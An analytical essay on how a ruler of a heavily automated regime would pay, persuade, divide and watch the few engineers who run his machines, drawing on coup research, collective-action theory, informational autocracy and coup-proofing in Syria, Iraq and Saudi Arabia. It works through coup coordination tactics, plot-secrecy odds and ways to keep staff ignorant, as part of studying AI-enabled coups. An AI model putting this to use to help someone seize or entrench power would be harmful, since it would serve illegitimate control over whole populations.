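In later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) predict that leaders will enlarge their coalitions when they mainly fear a revolt by outsiders and shrink them when they mainly fear a coup. If automation made revolts easier to suppress, a ruler would have more reason to fear his operators than the public, and on this theory he would try to depend on fewer operators.

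None of this answers the objection about who is in the coalition. Melnick and colleagues let supporters differ in how much the leader trusts them, but not in what they want or can do.

It may also be hard to say who belongs to the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that the selectorate and the winning coalition are doubtful concepts where no effective formal institutions govern how power changes hands. An automated regime would probably have this problem, because no constitution would state how many engineers a ruler needs, and the number could change whenever he redesigned the software.

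### Why specialists are not interchangeable

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that every supporter has equal weight and receives equal pay. This is reasonable for party delegates, who each have one vote, but it suits operators badly. Somebody who holds an access key can do far more damage than a technician at one power station, and a ruler could not make up for losing the key holder by hiring ten more guards.

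Operators also have choices that the model leaves out. They can bargain together instead of each deciding alone. They can take jobs abroad, so a foreign employer's offer may set their pay. Some might accept less money for interesting work, as many scientists do, while a guard might care more about a pension.

One way to adapt the model is to calculate W/S, the share of qualified people whose support the ruler needs, separately for each speciality. Suppose a ruler needs 95 guards from about 10,000 candidates and all five of his engineers, and only six people in the country can do the engineers' job. Overall, he needs about 1 percent of the qualified people. But the engineers would believe a rival who promised to keep them, because the rival would have almost nobody else to hire.

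If the rival needed all 100 people and offered them equal shares, each engineer would cost the ruler about four times as much as a guard. But there are only five engineers, so the total bill would be 12 percent of revenue. If the rival needed only the engineers, he could offer them everything. Keeping the five would then cost the ruler 40 percent of his revenue before he paid any guards. Training four more engineers, to give him ten to choose from, would reduce this to 18 percent.

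## Why a small group is easier to pay but also easier to organise

A ruler who depends on five engineers has fewer people to pay and watch than one who depends on five thousand. But five people can meet in a kitchen and agree on what to demand. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why group size matters.

### Free riding

Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each hopes to benefit from what the others do (free riding). If a strike wins higher pay for every technician, one who stayed at his desk gets the rise too, without the risk. If they all reason this way, nobody strikes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson made an exception for groups that are "quite small" and for groups that can force or induce their members to take part.

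Suppose a group could win $10 million by striking, to be shared equally among its members, and each striker considers the risk of punishment as bad as losing $20,000. In a group of 10, each share is $1 million. If one more striker raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, joining is worth $100,000 to him, so he should strike. In a group of 1,000, each share is only $10,000. One more striker might raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes joining worth $10 to him, too little to justify the risk.

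Part of this difference arises because the prize is fixed. Removing a cruel ruler, by contrast, benefits each member fully no matter how many others also benefit, and a large group is more likely to include someone angry enough to act alone. But members of a small group can more easily see who isn't helping. If nine people on a ten-person shift strike, they know who went to work.

Even a ruler with thousands of operators may face a small group that can organise. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that some members of a group may gain enough to act even if everyone else free rides. For example, the few operators who hold access keys could stop the system and win better conditions for all the operators. They would still have to rely on one another, and they might resent taking the risk for everyone else.

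### Joining the side that others will join

The free-rider problem applies more to strikes than to coups. A technician who sits out a strike loses nothing if it succeeds, but the winners of a coup may purge an officer who sat it out. In the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), undecided people therefore commit early instead of waiting, but they have difficulty knowing which side will win.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that insiders in a coup join the side they expect others to join. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person wants to do what the others are doing. Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups.

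*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They did not want to be on the losing side, and they felt responsible for their soldiers. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the idea that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and called off their attack on parliament.

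This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. They can also create this impression in a meeting. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan interviews Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject. Davidson describes plotters who gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as evidence that they have agreed. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way, even if most of the rest preferred the old government, as long as they did not know that about one another.

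A small calculation shows how punishment affects the choice. Suppose an operator gains 1 by ending up on the winning side, whichever it is. If he joins a coup that fails, the regime sends him to prison, which costs him 9. If he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, the new rulers demote him, which costs him 1. Let p be the chance that he thinks the coup has. He joins if:

p − 9(1 − p) > (1 − p) − p

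This means p must be above 83 percent. If the plotters would also imprison their opponents, he joins once p is above 50 percent. A ruler therefore gains from being more frightening than his rivals and from anything that lowers p. The ruler can survive even if all his operators dislike him, as long as each expects the others to stay.

A record of surviving coups lowers p. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers know that a regime that has defeated earlier coups is fairly strong, so they may not attempt another, however unhappy they become. Protest can raise p. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models a demonstration as a public signal that helps insiders act together, because they all see it and know that the others have seen it. A regime whose machines prevented protest would remove that signal. Its operators might still notice the discontent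 in their surveillance data, but each would be less sure how his colleagues interpreted it.

Orbach thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In July 1944, officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Hardly anyone believed them once it was clear Hitler had survived their bomb, because both sides assumed ordinary soldiers admired him too much to follow the plotters while he was alive. In Japan in February 1936, undecided officers turned against a revolt when the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered them to put it down. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station but lost, partly because President Erdogan could still address the country through an aide's phone.

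The German case matters most for an automated regime. An officer in 1944 could stay loyal without believing in Hitler, as long as he thought the men under him believed. A ruler might therefore get some benefit from propaganda that his engineers privately laugh at, if each suspects that the guards take it seriously.

Singh's finding about political beliefs may also apply less well to very small groups. One officer in a large army has little effect on who wins, so he can detest the likely winner and still join him. If a coup needs all five of the people who hold access keys, any one of them can stop it, so each person's opinion of the regime matters much more. In Capozza's model, a person's weight comes from his weapons, his authority and how close he is to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing. By that logic, shrinking the group gives a ruler more reason to care what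 each remaining member thinks.

### How many people can keep a secret

A plot has to stay secret until it starts. If each of n members has a chance x of informing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them betrays the plot is:

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

| People in the plot | Betrayed if each informs with probability 5% | Betrayed if each informs with probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
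| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

At 5 percent, a plot of 10 has a reasonable chance of staying secret and a plot of 100 has almost none. The probabilities are invented, but the effect of size is large enough to hold for most other values. The last column shows what might happen if the ruler offered a large enough reward for informing. A plot of 3 would then be less likely to stay secret than a plot of 10 was before.

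Plotters do not decide independently, though, because they choose friends, and friends tend to be reliable or unreliable together. Suppose that half of all plots consist of close friends who each have a 1 percent chance of informing, and that members of the other half each have a 9 percent chance. The average chance per member is still 5 percent, but the chance of betrayal falls to about 35 percent for a plot of 10 and 82 percent for a plot of 100. If all members of a plot made the same choice, the chance of betrayal would be 5 percent at any size.

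Fear of being informed on can lead a plotter to inform first. In a plot of 10, each member faces a 37 percent chance that one of the other nine will inform. If the ruler pardons only the first person to come forward, a nervous member may decide to be that person. The others know this, so they have more reason to come forward quickly too. In a plot of three, the risk from the other two is only about 10 percent, which is easier to tolerate.

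A ruler can also keep operators apart, for example by forbidding them to meet outside work. An organiser who does not know his colleagues well has to approach more of them to find willing ones. If he has to approach 20 people to find nine, the risk that someone reports him rises from about 40 percent to 64 percent, even if those who refuse are no more likely to inform than those who accept.

These methods also carry risks for the ruler. A big reward brings false accusations, and a ruler with only 120 qualified engineers cannot arrest everyone accused without losing staff the regime needs. Capozza argues that selective terror protects a regime while indiscriminate terror brings it down. Presumably an engineer who expects to go to prison either way has little to lose by joining a plot.

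Plotters do not have to recruit everybody in advance. Only ten of a hundred operators need to keep the secret if those ten can convince the other ninety, on the day of the coup, that the outcome is already decided. Their ruler is therefore less safe than the bottom row of the table suggests.

Plotters also have to worry about what they will do to one another if they win. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which some members of a ruling group can remove the others if their combined power is greater, and nobody can commit to not doing it again. If two people of unequal strength take power, the stronger will remove the weaker, so the weaker has no reason to join. A group of three can be stable if any two have more power combined than the third, because the weaker member of any pair knows that he would be removed next and so won't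 help remove the third.

The strongest member of a group is not necessarily safe. If four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have 12 together and can remove the strongest. Gehlbach and his co-authors report that the model's creators saw a parallel in the Soviet leaders who removed Lavrentii Beria, the security chief, after Stalin's death. An engineer with more dangerous access than his fellow plotters might worry that they would remove him too. But the model assumes that the survivors can manage without the people they remove. If the other plotters needed the engineer's skills to run the machines, he could trust them more, so a conspiracy of irreplaceable people would hold together better than one of generals.

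### What an irreplaceable person can demand

Operators can also threaten a ruler without plotting to overthrow him. Once his regime depends on a system that only they can run, they can refuse to run it unless he gives them a large share of what it is worth to him. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The engineers may have accepted ordinary salaries at first, when he could still have hired others or chosen a different design.

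Whether engineers get more by bargaining together depends on whether they can replace one another. Suppose a system is worth $1 billion a year to the ruler and five engineers can run it. The Shapley value, a common way of dividing a joint gain, gives each person the average amount he adds by joining, taken over every order in which the ruler and the engineers could join one at a time.

If the system needs all five engineers, it starts working only when the last of the six people arrives. Each person is last in one-sixth of the possible orders of arrival, so each gets $167 million. If any one engineer can run the system alone, it starts when the ruler arrives, unless he arrives first, so he gets five-sixths of the money. If the engineers bargain as one body, they and the ruler are the only two parties, and each party gets half.

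| | Each engineer, bargaining separately | Each engineer, bargaining together |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs all five | $167 million | $100 million |
| Any one of the five is enough | $33 million | $100 million |

Uniting triples the income of engineers who can replace one another, because the ruler can no longer play them off against each other. But if every engineer is essential, uniting lowers their income, because they then hold one veto together instead of one each.

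Essential engineers might still prefer to act together. If each of the five separately demanded $300 million, the total would be more than the system is worth, and the ruler would do better to abandon it. The ruler can also arrest an engineer who makes a demand alone, as a warning to the rest, but arresting all five would stop the system. So the engineers are in a stronger position as a group when the ruler is likely to respond with force, even if they might have to settle for less money.

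Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for using this kind of power in AI companies. It says a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave, whatever labour law required. Because each company fears that a rival will build whatever its own staff refuse to build, the post suggests that employees of two companies agree to strike together if either adopts a dangerous design. If a dictator kept rival agencies, their operators would need a similar agreement across agencies.

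### What technical staff have done together

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive to object to Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Nearly 4,000 of about 85,000 employees signed, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The employees had ended Google's part in the project, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors.

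Later protests at Google achieved less. In 2024 the company fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on the use of AI. It had nearly 1,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Two months later, Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon.

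Some staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have since tried to organise more formally. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the laboratory's 1,200 London employees were about to vote on a union. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on surveillance or automated killing. Management says a union could bargain only over matters like hours and holiday pay. Employees told Steinhorn that the company would struggle to replace them, and that they should organise before it could claim that automation had made them unnecessary.

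The most successful case was at OpenAI. On Friday, 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

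The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. Once several hundred people had signed, anyone still hesitating could see that the company might soon be empty. This resembles Singh's account of a coup, although the employees acted openly and used no force.

Employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement published in July. Its first 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Plotters in Singh's account try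 to create common knowledge with a radio broadcast.

The statement did not threaten the employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it called for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. One signatory from Google said that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

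Even so, most employees did not sign the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough count in which 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and probably include many people who do no research. Some employees may not have seen the letter in time.

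None of these people faced prison, and most could have found another well-paid job within weeks. A dictator's engineers could not safely sign a public list, because the police would read it. Soviet and Chinese scientists who signed petitions took risks much closer to those the operators would face. The American and British cases therefore cannot show how often operators would defy a dictator.

OpenAI's employees showed how fast technical staff can act together when they can see what their colleagues are doing. They needed about three days, less time than most rulers would need to train replacements. Their threat to leave was credible because nearly all of them made it and Microsoft had agreed to take them. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" were a small minority of the staff, and Google could expect most of its employees to keep working.

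The low share of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that fear is not the only thing that stops people from acting together. Thousands did not sign, even though their employers supported the statement and signing it carried little risk. Many of a ruler's operators may likewise prefer to get on with their work.

OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a leader, which is what a ruler would want from his engineers if a rival tried to remove him. It is hard to say how much they were motivated by belief in Altman and how much by money. Many employees owned shares and expected to sell some in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed if he had not come back.

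## Persuading people who know how the system works

The operators will often know when the ruler's machines fail, even if he tells everyone else that they are working. Guriev and Treisman's theory of informational autocracy centers on people with this kind of knowledge, the informed elite. The ruler in their theory survives by keeping these people quiet. An automated regime would also need its operators to turn up and do the work.

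### How an incompetent ruler can look competent

In the theory, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and only the informed elite can see which he is. Everyone would rather have a competent ruler, because people on average live better under one. If the public decides he is incompetent, it overthrows him.

The public judges a ruler by its own living standards, by his propaganda and by what the elite reports in independent media. He can use propaganda to blame a bad year on events outside his control, censor the media, or pay the elite to say nothing. But this leaves him less to spend on living standards, which also affect his reputation.

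Suppose people think there is a 60 percent chance that their ruler is competent. Living standards then fall, which happens in 20 percent of years under a competent ruler and 60 percent under an incompetent one. By Bayes' rule, they should lower their estimate to 33 percent. But the newspapers report nothing wrong. If people think the press would keep quiet about an incompetent ruler only 25 percent of the time, they should raise their estimate to 67 percent. If they know about the censorship and expect the press to keep quiet 90 percent of the time, they should raise it only to 36 percent. The ruler therefore has to hide the censorship as well as the bad news.

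Under Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru, intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. He dealt with one station owner by stripping him of his Peruvian citizenship, which put him in breach of the rules against foreign ownership of the media.

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) find that censoring the elite and buying it are substitutes. If censors already block nine out of ten critical reports, a ruler should pay only about a tenth as much to stop a journalist from writing one. Propaganda complements both methods, because people are more likely to believe good news if nobody contradicts it. In the model, the ruler may end up mostly buying the elite or mostly censoring it, depending on what its members expect one another to do.

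As the informed elite grows, a ruler has to pay or silence more people. At $50,000 each per year, bribing 2,000 people would cost $100 million, and bribing two million would cost $100 billion. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) conclude that rulers who rely on spin replace openly violent ones once the informed elite is large enough, and that democracy follows when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor. Taiwan fits this pattern, moving from open dictatorship under Chiang Kai-shek to a softer version late in his son's rule and then to full democracy in the 1990s.

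By this reasoning, the operators of an automated regime should be easy to buy, since there would be so few of them.

### Whether educated people see through it

If the theory is right, informed people in autocracies should think worse of their rulers than other people do. Guriev and Treisman tested this with the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used answers from 2006 to 2017 and counted anyone who had completed a university-level education as part of the informed elite.

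One question was whether the country's media had a lot of freedom. Where the press was free, graduates and other people gave about the same answers. In the most heavily censored countries, graduates were almost 8 percentage points less likely to say yes.

People were also asked whether they approved of their country's leadership. The comparison below is between graduates and non-graduates in the same country and year, adjusted for age, sex and the kind of place they lived in.

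| Type of regime | Graduates' approval compared with other people's |
|---|---|
| Non-democracies | 1.8 to 3.2 points lower |
| Flawed democracies | 2.0 to 4.0 points lower |
| Full democracies | 1.3 to 2.3 points higher |

Graduates in autocracies were more satisfied with their own lives than other people were, so the result doesn't just reflect a gloomier outlook. Their higher incomes didn't explain it in most autocracies either. In the harshest ones, though, the gap shrank to 1.2 points after adjusting for income, too small to distinguish from chance.

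These differences support the theory, but they are small. In an autocracy, approval of the ruler is only two or three percentage points lower among graduates than among similar people without degrees. A history graduate who sells insurance may know no more about the government than his neighbours do, so the poll probably understates how well an engineer inside the system would see through propaganda. Some people may have been afraid to criticise their rulers to an interviewer. Gallup also had little data on the most frightening regimes, with no surveys from North Korea or Syria and only one from Cuba.

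### Why silence is no longer enough

Guriev and Treisman distinguish their theory from selectorate theory, in which a ruler bribes the elite not to remove him. In their own theory, the elite's only power is its influence on the public, so the ruler bribes it to stay silent.

Automation would make an engineer's silence less valuable. If the public could no longer bring the ruler down, he would lose less when an engineer told a newspaper that the economy was shrinking. But he would lose much more if the engineer stopped working. He could then no longer use censorship as a substitute for pay, because censorship can't make an engineer repair a drone.

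The ruler also couldn't lie to the engineer about everything. Someone who maintains a face-recognition system has to know how often it picks out the wrong person, and if the ruler falsifies the error rate, the engineer will fix the wrong things. Propaganda about the regime's competence should fail when it concerns an operator's own work. It might still work on other subjects, since the engineer may not know how much money the treasury has left.

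A ruler who can't fool the operators could also behave worse. Gilli and Li (2019), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, model a bad dictator who governs well at first so that his backers will mistake him for a good one. Once they know what he is like, he stops pretending because he gains nothing by it. Gilli and Li offer this as one possible reason why rulers such as the Shah of Iran and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe began with popular reforms and later became more brutal. They also suspect that propaganda and similar tools are "intrinsically fragile". If they are right, a ruler surrounded by well-informed engineers would have less reason to govern well and would need some other way to keep them.

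### What operators can still be wrong about

A ruler who can't convince his engineers that he is competent might still influence their other beliefs, especially about things they can't easily check.

An engineer knows how well his software works, but he can't tell what his colleagues think. He may privately want the ruler gone and assume everyone else on his shift is loyal. If they all think this way, nobody will act. The ruler can encourage the mistake by making everybody applaud at meetings, praising informers in public and forbidding the conversations in which people would find out they agree.

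Staff in one department also find it hard to know whether the regime will last. A woman who runs a data centre's power supply can see that it has fuel for ten days, but she may not know whether the border guards are deserting. A ruler can try to convince her that the regime will last by inviting her to a military parade, announcing a ten-year building plan or showing her other departments' successes. These efforts will work less well if she has friends in the border guards who can tell her what is happening there.

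A ruler must also convince operators that he will keep them on. New leaders have an obvious reason to promise everyone this while they learn whom to trust. Automation makes such promises harder to believe, because an engineer may be building the system that will replace him, and he can see how much of his work it already does.

An engineer's doubts about keeping his job could be expensive for the ruler. Suppose the engineer earns $1 million a year and values a dollar promised for next year at 90 cents today. If he is certain he will keep the job indefinitely, it is worth $10 million to him. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that the ruler will dismiss him with nothing, it is worth only about $5.3 million. The ruler would have to pay him $1.9 million a year to make up the difference. The ruler could save the extra $900,000 a year by convincing the engineer that his job was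 secure, whether or not it was.

Operators may also disagree about whether the work is justified, even when they agree on the facts. An engineer can know that a system leads to innocent people's arrest and still think it prevents a civil war. The system's error rates don't show what would have happened without it. Foreign enemies are useful to a ruler for the same reason. Guriev and Treisman note that Kremlin spokesmen have, with some success, blamed bad economic news in Russia on foreign enemies instead of trying to censor it. Someone who knows the economic figures can still be wrong about their cause.

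Finally, operators may not know what their part of the system is for. A programmer who writes software that recognises people by their walk might think it will help find missing children.

### Propaganda that nobody believes

Some propaganda is so crude that it can hardly be meant to persuade. Every evening at seven, Chinese state television broadcasts a news programme that many viewers dislike and ridicule. A weak government could not make the whole country's broadcasters carry such a programme, so the daily broadcast shows viewers that the government is strong, whatever they think of the content.

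In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang tested this idea on 598 Chinese internet users in April 2016. He randomly split them into four groups. One read a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping, written by an editor at the official news agency, and saw a photograph of a slogan declaring state television "absolutely loyal". Another read an editorial that attacked a businessman for criticising the government. The third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had liked the state television gala for Chinese New Year, which many people in China had mocked. The fourth read nothing. Huang then asked everyone what they thought of China and its government, and whether they would join a "collective walk", a well-known code for a protest.

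People who read propaganda had worse opinions of the regime than those who read nothing, but they were also less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gala report seemed to reduce willingness to protest even though it did not clearly change opinions of the regime. When Huang divided people by education, political interest, national pride and support for strong government, every group thought worse of the regime after at least one of the messages, and none thought better of it.

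If the propaganda had frightened people into giving safer answers, they would probably have praised the government too, but they criticised it more. Fear may still explain part of the result on protest, because that question was the most dangerous to answer.

In an earlier study, Huang similarly found that political education courses generally failed to persuade Chinese college students but made them believe in the government's capacity for social control, according to *Study*, a UC Merced news article on his research. He told the university that governments issue propaganda nobody believes "as a signal of their strength".

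Neither group consisted of officials or security engineers. But other scholars think rulers also aim this sort of propaganda at their own staff. *Twisted tongue*, a study of the limits of China's propaganda in crises, describes crude propaganda as a way to dominate junior officials as well as the public. It cites Carter and Carter's 2023 book *Propaganda in Autocracies*, among other works, for the view that such propaganda intimidates people. A junior official who has to repeat an absurd slogan, and hears all his colleagues repeat it, learns that none of them dares to refuse.

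Propaganda signals strength because it takes many obedient people to produce, so an automated regime would have difficulty using it this way. If AI wrote the slogans and machines put them on every screen, the display would show only that the ruler still controlled the machines, which his engineers would already know. He might do better to make the engineers recite the slogans themselves, because then each could see the others obey.

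The other difficulty is that the propaganda in Huang's experiment made people more interested in moving abroad, by 0.047 on the same scale. A ruler who fears only protests might not mind if discontented people want to leave, but one who has 120 qualified engineers and needs 100 of them would mind a great deal, even if the propaganda had made them all too frightened to rebel.

### Telling officials more than the public

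Communist governments gave their officials news that they kept from the public. TASS, the Soviet news agency, compiled restricted bulletins of foreign news for officials. In China, Xinhua, the state news agency, published translated foreign reports in *Reference News*, which for many years only approved readers could obtain. Xinhua also sent leaders confidential reports on domestic problems that the newspapers could not discuss.

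A restricted bulletin had a practical use, since an official who doesn't know about a grain shortage can't respond to it. It may also have helped with loyalty by showing the reader that the government trusted him and had put him above the public. He may have believed it more readily than the newspapers, giving the bulletin's editors a chance to influence him through what they included, for example by reporting foreign threats in full and foreign living standards only briefly.

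These bulletins show that both governments thought it worth the risk to give their own people better information, and an automated regime would have the same reason to do so. They do not prove that the bulletins made anyone more loyal, and some readers could have learned from them how much the newspapers lied.

An automated regime could also control access to information more precisely. A Soviet official could lend his bulletin to a friend, but a computer system can show each engineer only the data for his own part of the work and record everything he opens. That would make it easier to tell operators the truth about their own jobs while hiding most other information.

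### Keeping staff ignorant of the whole system

Dividing up information in this way can also hide the purpose of the work. The programmer whose software recognises people by their walk doesn't need to know that another team uses the results to pick targets for drones. If he never finds out, the ruler doesn't have to convince him that the targets deserve to be attacked.

People can work less effectively when they don't know what their work is for, as happened in the American atomic bomb project. At Los Alamos, the army at first did not tell the young technicians who ran the calculating machines what their numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that after he got permission to tell them, they began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods. These technicians were happy to help win the war. If Feynman had told them something that appalled them,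 they might have slowed down or walked out, so his story supports telling people the purpose only when they are likely to approve of it.

Ignorance also makes repairs harder, because many faults arise where two parts of a system meet. If the teams running those parts don't know what the other does, someone who understands both has to step in, as the government's cyber-security staff did for Mytel's technicians in Myanmar. A ruler can keep most of his staff ignorant, but not the few who make the whole system work, and they also have the most power to turn it against him.

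Keeping staff ignorant of what the system does works better for some jobs than others. Data-centre crews can keep the electricity on without knowing what the computers are doing. A supervisor who approves each drone strike will know what she is doing unless the ruler lies to her about the targets. If she discovers the lie, she may stop believing anything else he tells her.

### Whether pay and surveillance are enough

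A sceptic could say that none of this is necessary, and that a ruler should pay his operators well, watch them closely and let them think what they like. Guriev and Treisman's own theory gives this view some support, because in it the people whom a ruler bribes know that he is incompetent. Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers, most of whom played down their political beliefs, also support it.

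Pay works partly through an engineer's beliefs about the future, because a ruler can only promise her next year's salary. If he paid her years in advance, she could take the money and leave.

How well surveillance deters people also depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose an engineer could sell the system's access codes for $1 million and would consider the punishment as bad as losing $3 million. He will refuse if he thinks his chance of being caught is more than one in three. An engineer who knows nothing about the monitoring might guess one in two. One who helps maintain it might know that the real chance is one in five. To deter him, the ruler would have to threaten a harsher punishment or improve the monitoring.

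The sceptic can reasonably reply that a ruler can create these beliefs without propaganda. If he pays on time for ten years and catches most thieves, his operators will expect him to go on doing so. He needs to manage their beliefs only when the truth would not reassure them, or when he has not been in power long enough to prove it. A rich and secure ruler might therefore spend almost nothing on persuading his staff, while a new or failing one would need to persuade them much more. A failing ruler may find this difficult, since his engineers could be among the first to notice that he is failing.

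The ruler doesn't need his operators to admire him, either. The beliefs that matter most for pay and surveillance are about how strong the regime is and what it will do, and operators can hold them while despising the ruler. This makes the claim that an automated regime must manage its operators' beliefs more plausible but also more modest. The regime may only have to convince them that it will last, that it will keep its promises and that their colleagues won't rebel.

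Work that nobody can easily check is the main exception. If an engineer notices a weakness that would let a rival take over the drones, he can report it or say nothing. Surveillance will not reveal what he noticed. The ruler could reward engineers for each weakness they report, but that would tempt some to create weaknesses and then report them. An engineer who believes in the regime or fears its enemies would probably report the weakness without a reward.

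## Dividing, watching and selecting the operators

A ruler can also organise his staff so that no small group of them could overthrow him, whatever they think of him. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

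Quinlivan found the same five methods in all three countries:

- giving the most sensitive posts to relatives and others with special loyalties;
- building a second army beside the regular one;
- having several security agencies watch the army and one another;
- training regular officers well in the technical side of their work;
- spending enough money to keep all this going.

He chose regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how many others used these methods and fell. But it explains how each method works, which helps in judging whether that method would work on engineers. The technical equivalents are extrapolations, because no automated regime exists on which to test them.

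### Relatives and fellow believers

Quinlivan uses the term "community of trust" for a group whose members are willing to act together. These groups can be tiny. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, and the Saudi royal family about 0.2 percent of Saudi Arabia's. The Alawites, Asad's religious minority, were about 12 percent of Syrians.

Quinlivan calculated whether the Alawites could have policed Syria alone. Out of every 1,000 Syrians, about 14 were Alawite men aged 20 to 39. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but a country in internal conflict may need as many as 20, as Northern Ireland did. Even if every young Alawite man had joined the security forces, there would have been too few for a serious conflict. Rulers therefore reserved the posts that matter most in a coup for their own people and recruited more widely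 for the rest.

Automation would make numbers less of a problem and skill more of one. Suppose that one person in 100,000 can run the machines, in a country of 20 million. That makes 200 people. A tribe with 0.1 percent of the population would probably include none of them, and a minority with 12 percent would include about 24. The ruler could send his nephews to study computer science, but this takes years and some of them will be bad at it. (He could also hire foreigners, as the Gulf monarchies do.)

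Alternatively, relatives could hold the access keys while outsiders write the software, so that no change takes effect until a relative approves it. But a relative who can't read code has to take the engineer's word for what it does, whereas one who commands a brigade can see for himself whether its tanks have left the barracks. If the relative with the keys refuses to approve anything, he prevents a takeover but also leaves every fault unrepaired.

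Relatives also have their own ambitions. Asad's most dangerous rival was his brother. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials, who later defected, came back and were murdered.

### A second army

A parallel army must be strong enough to fight near the capital, though not necessarily to win a civil war against the regular army. It must also take its orders from the ruler through a separate chain of command. The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, and some of its main garrisons lie between the capital and the regular army.

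The parallel army can itself become the threat. Asad put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, which had four brigades in and around Damascus. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him, so he brought loyal units into the city. The two sides confronted each other for more than a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent a planeload of senior officers, including Rifaat, to Moscow, where they had to wait for his permission to return.

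Saddam's Republican Guard had about one brigade when his war with Iran began in 1980 and eventually grew to 28 brigades. By then it needed far more men than his home town could supply. After the 1991 Gulf War, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect itself from the regular Guard.

A ruler with drones could keep two fleets, each with its own engineers, data centre and access keys. This would protect him much less if the fleets shared software. Suppose a plotter has a 5 percent chance of finding a way into either fleet. If the fleets share nothing, his chance of getting into both is 0.25 percent. If 4 of those 5 percentage points come from shared software, the chance of getting into both rises to about 4 percent. Fully separate software needs separate developers, and a ruler who has 120 qualified engineers and needs 100 of them for one system can't staff two.

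Asad also had weeks to move troops and talk to his brother. Drones might fight much faster. If the first team to strike could destroy the other's fleet within minutes, each team would have a reason to strike first, and the ruler might have no time to intervene.

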